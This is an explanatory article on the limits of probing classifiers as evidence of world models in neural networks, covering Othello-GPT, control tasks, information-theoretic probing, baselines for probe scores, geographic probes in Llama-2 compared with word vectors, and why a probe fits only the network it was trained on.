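# Limits of probing as a test of world models: why results are tied to one network, and how far they carry to others

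## What a probing evaluation of a world model does

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries. A researcher feeds the network many inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a known fact about each input from those numbers. If the probe predicts the fact well on new inputs, the network holds that fact in some readable form. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of probing on language-processing networks and its known weaknesses. Probes have supplied much of the evidence that networks can form world models, even when they are trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. A world model is an internal representation of the state of some environment, such as the position on a game board.

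### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The function is computed in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes a new vector on. The numbers that a network computes internally for a given input are its activations. An engineer may choose to give a layer 512 activations, but doesn't choose what each one represents, which depends on the course of training.

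Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or moves in a game, and computes a vector for each position in the sequence. Within each layer, an attention step moves information between positions and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The important detail for probing is that a layer does not replace the vector it receives but adds to it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write this as

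h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)),

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and F is whatever that layer computes. The final vector is therefore the starting vector of the token plus the sum of everything the layers have added. This running vector is the residual stream. A fact that an early layer writes into it can stay readable many layers later, so anyone who wants to probe a transformer has to choose a layer and a position at which to look.

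Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the standard form of the probe. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network without disturbing it. Their probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector and the matrix W and vector b are the probe's own weights. These weights give each possible answer a score that is a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, while the network stays frozen. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, for example softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe compute things that no weighted sum can express.

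A linear probe is weaker than more complex probes, but it is useful because it measures how easily a simple model can extract a fact from a layer, rather than whether the layer contains the fact at all. Alain and Bengio point out that processing an input can never add information about it, so no later layer can contain more information than the raw input. They show why the amount of information is a poor measure by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person of the danger. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that a linear probe for the image's class had a 99% error at the input and 31% after the last block of layers, even though the information could not have increased along the way.

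### What counts as a world model

"World model" has no universally accepted definition, as *Beyond World Models* (2025) notes, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says the term's range of uses "conceals as much as it reveals". Some definitions are demanding. For example, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, include the dynamics, rules, objects and causal relations of an environment, so that an agent can use the model to simulate what would happen. Probing studies usually look for less, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, wrote a definition that fits them. The table illustrates the parts of that definition with the paper's hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner and with Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves of the board game Othello.

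| Part of the scheme | Robot vacuum | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| World, W | a real living room | the game in progress |
| Observation function, α | the camera | writing down the moves |
| Input, X | the camera's images | the list of moves so far |
| Activations, Z | numbers inside the control network | the residual stream at one layer |
| Output, Y | signals to the motors | probabilities for the next move |
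| Simplified state, M | the robot's state on a floor plan | the contents of the 64 squares |

Cutting the network at Z divides it into a first half f₁, which runs from input to activations, and a second half f₂, which runs from activations to output. A modelling function φ takes the full world to the simplified state: it is what a person does who looks at the room and marks the robot's place on the plan. The activations contain a world model M if there is a simple map g from Z to M such that

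φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for the states w of the world. Two routes then lead to the same mark on the floor plan. One goes directly from the room. The other goes through the camera and the first half of the network, and g reads off the result. In practice g is the probe. Since trained networks are rarely exact, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg ask only that the equation hold to a good approximation.

The map g has to be simple, because otherwise anyone could pick an arbitrary function g, call its output M, and claim that the network models M. Requiring a sensible M, such as the board, does not solve this problem. If a network merely copied its input, a powerful enough g could recover the list of moves from the activations and replay the game. This g would produce a perfect board, but its success would only show that the moves determine the board and that f₁ had preserved them. The researcher must therefore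 fix a class of permitted maps in advance, such as single neurons, all linear maps, or networks with a limited number of hidden units. The function φ also has to be simple, in the looser sense that a person can understand it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here g reads off that neuron, and φ is the judgement of a human labeller.

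Requiring g to be simple is still not enough, because an equally simple map may recover the state directly from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no map from the same simple class, applied directly to X, gives the same result as g applied to Z. Counts of which words occur near which other words already contain rough linear traces of geography and social structure, so finding a map of the world in a language model with a linear probe does not by itself show that the model learned one. Their other example is a dynamical system with an n-dimensional state, from which a single number is recorded at each time step. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings generally determines the whole hidden state. A network trained to predict the next reading might therefore seem to have discovered the hidden system when it had only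 retained its input.

The condition can be awkward to check because the input and the activations often differ in size, and a linear map from the larger space has more weights to tune. For such cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a control in which f₁ is replaced with a random function to see whether an equally simple probe does as well.

They add two further conditions. A world model is "emergent" if a simple map cannot recover it from the output either, since otherwise the task more or less forces the network to represent it. It is "causal" if the second half of the network depends on it. The scheme does not require the network to represent how the state changes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) make this criticism of the whole line of research in *From States to Dynamics*, arguing that reading off board states gives little evidence about whether a network has captured the rules that lead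 from one board to the next.

### Othello-GPT, step by step

Othello suits this kind of study because the moves are only indirectly related to the state of the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, but a record of the game lists only the squares where the players placed their discs, not the colours.

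In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, with 512 numbers in its residual stream, on 20 million such records of games played with random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square outside the centre, and the network's only task was to predict the next token. It received no board, no rules, and no indication that the tokens for neighbouring squares such as B4 and C4 are related. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The team also trained a network without any games that began with one particular opening move, which removes a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02%, so memorising whole games cannot explain the result.

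The researchers ran partial games through the trained network and recorded one layer's 512 activations at the latest move. A short program replayed the same moves to determine whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Each example paired an activation vector with the true content of a square, and the team kept back a fifth of the examples for testing. They trained one probe per square, so linear probes for the full board use 64 matrices of 512 × 3 weights, about 98,000 weights in all. They repeated this at every layer, and again on an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

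Linear probes did badly on the trained network, where their error never fell below 20%. They were not much worse on the untrained network, with an error of 26.7% in its best layer. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong on about 47% of squares, so even random weights preserve some information about the moves. At layer 7, nonlinear probes with one hidden layer erred on 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation is fundamentally nonlinear.

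The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she did not find this convincing. She thought the activations might be no more than a compressed list of moves, which the nonlinear probe turned into a board. The untrained network partly answers this objection, because its activations also hold a scrambled record of the moves, and the same kind of probe could recover little of the board from it. But the control does not rule out the possibility that training arranges the moves in a way that makes it easier for the probe to work out the board.

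Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but changed the labels from black, white or empty to mine, yours or empty, relative to the current player. The accuracy of linear probes had peaked at about 75% with the old labels, but with the new ones it passed 99% in the later layers, reaching 99.6%.

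A little arithmetic shows how a change of labels can do this. Suppose a disc counts as +1 if it is "mine" (the current player's) and −1 if it is "yours", and the turn counts as +1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc's absolute colour is then the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the network holds the relative colour and the turn side by side, a linear probe for black and white must fail, because it can only form weighted sums and no weighted sum of the two numbers gives their product. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer can compute the product and so can succeed, which matches what Li and colleagues saw.

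The 75% also looks less impressive when checked this way. Once a square is occupied, it never becomes empty again, so occupancy is a linear function of the list of moves, as Li and colleagues note in a footnote. Someone who knew which squares were occupied and guessed their colours at random would be right on roughly 76% of squares. For linear maps, then, the "learned" part of this world model is the colours, not the empty squares. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checks four influential probing claims more systematically, including the one about the Othello board, by comparing probe scores with what can be predicted from the input text alone.

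Nanda and colleagues took their own success as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A spectator naturally labels the pieces black and white, but a network that predicts both sides' moves in turn can make better use of a relative code, which labels pieces by whether they belong to the player about to move. The first team did not know which code to look for, and their wrong guess made a linear representation look nonlinear.

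Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence after the linear result, and became more convinced when she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. Both teams had also edited the network's internal representation of the board and seen the predicted moves change to match. She is still unsure what sort of model the network has, since later work suggests that it computes the board using a large collection of local rules of thumb. An accurate probe is compatible with that, because it shows that the board can be read from a certain layer but not how the network computed it.

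Most probing of world models traces back to these two studies. Both are about the same small network, with 25.3 million parameters. Researchers still use it as a standard test case; Cao and colleagues trained new probes on it in November 2026.

### One network and the next

A method for finding a world model in one system may not work on another. Ying and colleagues propose testing AI agents on unfamiliar games and would like to inspect the model of the game that each agent builds as it plays, but they observe that the methods for doing so are "heavily dependent on the agent's architecture". Some agents write an explicit program or a set of rules to describe the game, which an evaluator can simply read. A neural network has no such text to read, so the evaluator has to study activations and attention patterns or train probes on particular layers. If the network is a language model, the evaluator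 can also ask it questions about the game.

Ying and colleagues contrast programs with neural networks, but a probe also depends on the particular neural network it was trained on. In the definition above, g is a map from Z, and Z is the activation space of one network. If a second network has 768 activations per position where the first had 512, the old probe cannot take them as input. If the sizes match, the probe will run, but there is no reason to trust its output, because neurons may have entirely different roles in two separately trained copies of one design, as Alain and Bengio point out. The remaining choices are also specific to the network under study: the layer, the position in the sequence, the class of permitted probes and, as the two Othello encodings show, the labels.

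People who ask whether a probing result "generalises" to other models may be asking any of three questions, and evidence on one often doesn't help answer another.

Probe transfer means using a probe trained on network A on network B, without retraining it on labelled data from B. Some conversion between the two sets of activations may come first. The evaluator needs access to B's activations but, as one would want with a general measuring instrument, does not need to know the true state of the world for B's inputs.

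In a replication, the researcher repeats the whole procedure on B and trains a new probe with new labelled examples, so only the procedure carries over. The Othello findings have replicated well. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks, with between one and eight layers, and fitted new linear probes to each. In the eight-layer network, the probes' best accuracy was 75.8% for black and white and 99.5% for mine and yours, almost exactly the earlier figures. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, also found accurate linear probes for mine, yours and empty in networks trained on variants of the game with altered rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested other network designs on Othello, using seven language models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that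 all of them learn the layout of the board.

These probe retrainings do not test whether a probe from one network would work on another. Two networks may represent the same board equally well but in unrelated coordinates, so that replication succeeds and direct transfer fails. However, if a linear probe from network A works on network B after a linear conversion, replication with linear probes could also have succeeded, because the conversion and the probe together form a linear probe on B.

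Extrapolation means drawing a conclusion about a model nobody has probed from results on models that have been probed. It requires no labels or access to the new model, so it takes little effort and is easy to do without noticing. Nanda and colleagues write in an appendix that they expect their findings to extend to larger language models. Li and colleagues were more cautious in 2022 and listed the step from Othello to models of natural language as an open question. Extrapolation depends on the new model resembling the old ones in the respects that matter, which are hard to know beforehand. Li and colleagues' own experiments show that results can differ even between networks of identical design. They trained a second network of the same design on records of human championship games, a much smaller collection in which the players were trying to win. The best nonlinear probes on that network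 erred on 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% on the first network, and were at layer 4 instead of layer 7.

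## What a probe score says, and when two scores can be compared

A probe's score depends on the network, the kind of probe, the number of examples the probe learns from, and how predictable the boards are to begin with. Li and colleagues' probes did worse on the Othello network trained on championship games. This suggests that the network represents the board less accurately, but the other factors may also have affected the score.

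### What the probe learns by itself

A probe may itself learn some of the abilities that a researcher credits to the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme example. Some image-captioning systems attach a language model to a frozen image encoder and train only the language model. The language model then fits the usual description of a probe on the encoder, but its fluent captions do not show that the encoder represents grammar.

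Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far ordinary probes have the same problem. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word of a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. To find out what a probe could manage alone, they invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then defined

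selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the second was so good at memorising words that its result is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy on the real task still at 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

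Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that knowing the word is a large part of knowing its part of speech. The first layer's small lead in accuracy might then have nothing to do with grammar. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials.

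Control tasks remain in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the standard baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position a state came from. The researchers shuffled the true labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. They then compared the real and control probes by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 higher for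 LLaMA 3.1 8B. This kind of control protects only against the shortcut it was built for, so researchers have to identify that shortcut first.

Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompting-based probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although other experiments in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Each word always gets the same random label, so activations that identify the word contain all the information a probe needs to predict the label. A network that makes words easy to recognise will therefore raise the control score, whereas Hewitt and Liang had assumed that random labels cannot be present in the activations and that only the probe can be responsible for a high score.

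### What the input already contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe either reads a fact or learns the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the fact to be predicted and R the activations. H(T) is the uncertainty about the fact beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains for someone who knows the activations and makes the best possible use of them. No probe can have an average loss below H(T | R), so H(T) minus the probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information. A stronger probe gives a tighter bound, and on this view researchers should always use the best one they can train. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising a great many words.

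They then argue that a perfect probe could not rank two networks. As Alain and Bengio had noted, processing an input adds no information, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S), where S is the sentence. If every sentence produces different activations, which is close to certain with real-valued vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score from every network that keeps its inputs distinct, including an untrained one. That score would measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, or how well moves determine an Othello board.

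Real probes do give different scores, and a formula in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows where the differences come from:

probe loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best predictions that the activations allow. If two networks are tested on the same data, H(T) is the same for both. If neither network has lost anything relevant from its input, I(T; R) is also the same, and the losses differ only in the last term, which depends on how well each probe learned. The comparison then measures how easily a particular kind of probe, with a particular amount of training data, can extract the fact. Pimentel and colleagues called this ease of extraction and asked the field to define it properly, but did not attempt a definition themselves. Voita and Titov offer one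 answer in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to convey the probe, so a fact that is hard to extract gets a longer code even if the final accuracy is high.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. On parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty. On grammatical relations between words, its largest lead was about 12%, in English. In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −4.2%. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The estimate was negative because the probes had limited data and learned less well from BERT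 than from fastText, which shows that even an estimate of information depends on the probe.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg accepts that simple features of the input may predict much of the answer, and proposes measuring how much. The measure works with accuracy or with R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains. (An R² of 1 is perfect, and a value below 0 is worse than always guessing the mean.) The floor is the best score attainable from a restricted description of the input, which the researcher should choose before seeing any probe results. The ceiling is the best score attainable from the full input. Between them lies the headroom, and the normalised score is the fraction of it that the probe recovers:

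U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and a negative U means it does worse. With this floor, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a "learned" world model becomes a matter of degree.

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used features that record whether a player has placed a disc on a square, which player it was and how long ago, while ignoring every capture. These features predict 80% of squares correctly. Garg's linear probe for black, white or empty scored 74%, so

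U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The probe scores lower than a person would by recording where each player moved and never flipping a disc. With the labels mine, yours or empty, the linear probe scored about 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which gives a U of about 0.92 when calculated from the unrounded figures. In the relative code, a linear probe can recover almost everything that the captures add to the board.

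These values depend on the choice of floor. If the features record only the move number and the square's position, the floor for black, white or empty drops to 0.62, and the linear probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of scoring below the floor. The values also depend on how well the probe was trained. Garg's nonlinear probe for the same labels scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom above the stricter floor, but it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' original nonlinear probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would give a U of roughly 0.9. The two sets of test positions may not match exactly, but the gap is large for one network and one type of probe.

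Two of Garg's other examples show why raw scores from different data are hard to compare. The first concerns scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The probe's target depends partly on technical noise, which sequencing depth alone can predict, and partly on real biological variation. The probe had an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and only 0.57 on another, but depth alone gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. With a ceiling of 0.97 on both, the probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first and 52% on the second, so most of the apparent difference came from the data.

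In the second example, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, as a medical meta-analysis does. The network receives each study's result and its sampling variance. To weight the studies correctly, it also has to infer how much the true effects differ between them. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight, and the floor was what the sampling variances alone could predict. Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise swamped the real differences between studies:

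| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered, U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw scores fell sharply on the new data because there was less to find, not because the representation fell apart. No method could have scored above 0.47, and the network recovered about the same share of the available headroom as before. Conditional probing, an older remedy, would have missed this. It reports how much the activations add to a probe that already has the simple features, and that gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the headroom had also halved. A steady U does not guarantee good performance, because it describes only what a probe can read. The error of the network's predictions rose from 1.03 times to about twice that of an ideal method that is given the hidden differences.

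The measure is rougher for language models. Nobody can estimate the best possible prediction of a city's location from its name, since that takes outside knowledge, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1. This can only lower a positive U, while a floor that is too low raises it. U also becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. In one set of role-played conversations, word counts alone predicted the user's education with 97% accuracy. A published probe's 96% accuracy then gives a U of −0.24, which mostly reflects how small the gap between floor and ceiling was.

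### Places and dates in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) searched for a literal map of the world inside three Llama-2 models. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. On places around the world not used to train the probes, R² was 0.881 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.896 for 13 billion and 0.911 for 70 billion. Nonlinear probes did little better. The scores for New York City were much lower, at 0.219, 0.237 and 0.359, but they also rose with model size, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might form detailed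 maps of single cities.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw a possible flaw in this evidence. A network might record only which country a place is in. A linear probe could then multiply each country feature by that country's average latitude, add the results and produce a respectable map. The geography would be in the probe, which learned it from the labels. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, where 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, this figure rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without places from that country. With boroughs of New York left out, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence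 that the network has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

Comparing model sizes is also complicated because larger models give the probe more weights. A linear probe has one weight per activation for each number it predicts, so it had 4,096 weights per coordinate on the smallest model and 8,192 on the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that this leaves room for substantial memorisation. As a check, they reduced the activations to their main directions of variation, called principal components, and trained much smaller probes on those. With few components, these probes ranked places well from south to north and west to east, but they needed more components to predict the coordinates accurately.

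Garg computed a floor for these datasets from spelling alone, using counts of two- to four-letter sequences in each name. For places around the world, the floor was 0.61, and the probes on the 7-billion and 70-billion models closed 70% and 77% of the gap between it and a perfect score. The claim that Llama-2 knows roughly where places are passes this test. For New York City, the floor was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model scored 0.22, below that interval, and the larger model scored 0.36, within it. Names in the city often contain a borough or a number, so the improvement with size may only mean that the larger model uses such clues better.

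### The same map from word vectors

Spelling is a weak baseline for a language model because it carries no information about how people use a name. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried a stronger one, static word vectors. GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText give each word a list of 300 numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near it, and the list stays the same whatever the context. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with the same places, historical figures, training and test split, and type of linear probe. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death.

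Two people with the same name get the same average of word vectors. Barenholtz therefore also tested entity vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each Wikipedia article, and extracted activations from two language models, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. The table compares them on the places and people that have an entity vector. Paired figures are for latitude and longitude. The columns headed "order" give the correlation between predicted and true values within a country or century. A probe that recovers only the country or century scores 0.

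| | Places, R² | Order within country | Median error, km | Year of death, R² | Order within century | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 160 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
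| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

The entity vectors have the same R² as Pythia on places, and their R² on dates is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. Yet Pythia's median error on places is 1,192 km, about half that of the entity vectors. Because R² squares each error, a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can offset good accuracy elsewhere.

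Barenholtz finds that most of the language models' advantage over word vectors lies in choosing the right country or century. A predictor that was given only each place's country, and returned the average position of that country's places, would have an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models' scores. One that was given only each person's century would have an R² of 1.00 after rounding. The historical figures span nearly 2,800 years, so even a high R² is almost no evidence that a model can put two people from the same century in order, and none of the representations in the table can do so.

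The evidence on order within countries favours the language models more than the table suggests. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything a linear map could predict from the country labels, which reduced the probe's R² to 0.01 or less. But a new probe trained on what was left of Llama-2's activations ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had probably used its weights mainly to separate countries, because that raises its score most. When Barenholtz also removed everything GloVe could predict linearly, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2's activations contain some geography within countries that GloVe does not account for, and the standard probe misses much of it.

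Nothing worked well on unfamiliar continents. Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, for each continent in turn:

| | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² | Year of death with a period left out, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

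Every score for places is worse than guessing the mean. If a network held one map of the globe in linear coordinates, a probe fitted on four continents should locate places on the fifth, so these results count against a single linear map. They do not rule out regional maps, or a map in some other form that a linear probe can fit within each region but cannot extend to a new one. The language models do have a real advantage on dates, since they are the only ones in the comparison with a positive R² on a period missing from the probe's training data.

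The entity vectors can also serve as a floor in Garg's formula. With spelling as the floor, Llama-2-7B recovered 70% of the headroom on world places. With the entity vectors' 0.79 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, its share is about half, and Pythia's is close to zero. The sets of places differ slightly, but the share drops mainly because the entity-vector floor measures what can be predicted from fixed associations between words once someone has identified the place, whereas the spelling floor measures only what can be predicted from the name itself. A network that learned those associations from its training text has still learned something about the world. Barenholtz disagrees with Gurnee and Tegmark about whether that should be called a map.

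Barenholtz reports similar results for claims about inner states. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85–0.88, compared with 0.91–1.00 for the 25 language models in the original study. They also classified characters' emotions in stories written under instructions never to name the emotion, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.88. The original stories were unavailable, so Barenholtz used a set that another researcher had generated with the same prompt.

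He argues only that accurate decoding, including on new places from familiar countries, fits both explanations, and he does not conclude that language models lack world models. The entity vectors have an unfair advantage because each place is already identified and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. He presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough for most of the probe's performance, and leaves open whether the language models' remaining lead comes from richer associations or from something different in kind. The largest language model he tested has 7 billion parameters, while the strongest claims are about much larger ones. His tests also don't address experiments that edit activations and observe the output.

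### Ranking two models

To compare how well two networks represent the world, a researcher must use probe scores from the same inputs and the same target. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a probe's loss depends on the scale and variability of the target as well as on the activations. R² corrects for scale but still depends on the spread of the test items. If a probe's latitudes are typically off by 5 degrees and the latitudes of the test places have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, R² is 1 − 25/625, or 0.96. If the standard deviation is 7 degrees, the same error gives 1 − 25/49, or 0.49. The text around the input should also match. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores dropped more than they expected when they put ten random tokens in front of each name.

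A probe's score depends as much on how the items are divided into training and test sets as on the items themselves. Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 for latitude on a random split and −0.22 when whole continents were left out of training, a far bigger difference than any between models in the same column. Related items also need to stay on the same side of the split. Gurnee and Tegmark kept each artist's songs together because otherwise a probe could predict a new song's date from its artist.

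The two probes should belong to the same family, train on the same number of examples, and use the same procedure for limiting their weights. If the networks differ in width, the researcher can reduce both sets of activations to the same number of features. Barenholtz cut all the language models' activations to 300 principal components to match the word vectors. Llama-2's R² for latitude fell from 0.88 to 0.86, and Pythia's from 0.76 to 0.74. Extra width explains little of the models' lead over word vectors here, though it may matter more where training examples are scarce.

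Two scores can be compared only if the rule for choosing a layer is also the same. If a researcher tries every layer and reports the best test score, a network with 80 layers has more chances of a lucky result than one with 32. Barenholtz chose layers using a separate part of the training data and scored the chosen layer once on the test items. For the held-out continents, he fixed the layer in advance at 60% of the network's depth, so that no item from the held-out continent could influence the choice.

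The last things to compare are the floor and ceiling. If both are the same for the two networks, U cannot change their order, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides by the same headroom. It can still show that the comparison means little, as with New York City, where neither model clearly beats spelling. When the networks receive different information, their floors and ceilings may differ, and the order can change. For example, an Othello network that sees only the last twenty moves has a lower ceiling than one that sees the whole game, and its probe score should be judged against that lower ceiling.

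A difference that remains after these checks may still be due to the choice of test items. The difference in R² for places between the entity vectors and Pythia was 0.00, but when Barenholtz repeatedly resampled the countries, the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.05. A gap of a few hundredths between two models could therefore easily depend on which countries were in the test. Larger gaps, like the one between Llama-2 and Pythia, are less likely to be due to the test items, but their cause is harder to establish. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the gap comes from the training text, which was about 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia. The two models also differ in size and design, and matching the probes doesn't help show which of these differences caused the gap.

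## Why a trained probe fits only its own network

Every comparison between models so far has used a new probe for each network. Reusing a probe would avoid labelling new examples, but it can fail even when the two networks behave identically. Such networks can still store the same fact in different coordinates, and a probe's weights are meaningful only in the coordinates of the network it was trained on.

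### Same outputs, different coordinates

The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation vector h by a matrix U, which has one row for each possible next token. The results are called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Now take any invertible matrix A, and suppose that a second network produces Ah wherever the first produces h, and uses UA⁻¹ as its output matrix. Its logits are

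(UA⁻¹)(Ah) = U(A⁻¹A)h = Uh,

so it gives every token the same probability on every input. No test that looks only at inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart.

A linear probe with weights w computes wh on the first network. On the second network, whose activations are Ah, the same probe computes wAh, which is generally a different number. The weights wA⁻¹ recover the original reading, because (wA⁻¹)(Ah) = wh. The fact is therefore just as readable in the second network, but to read it a researcher needs either A or enough labelled examples to train a new probe.

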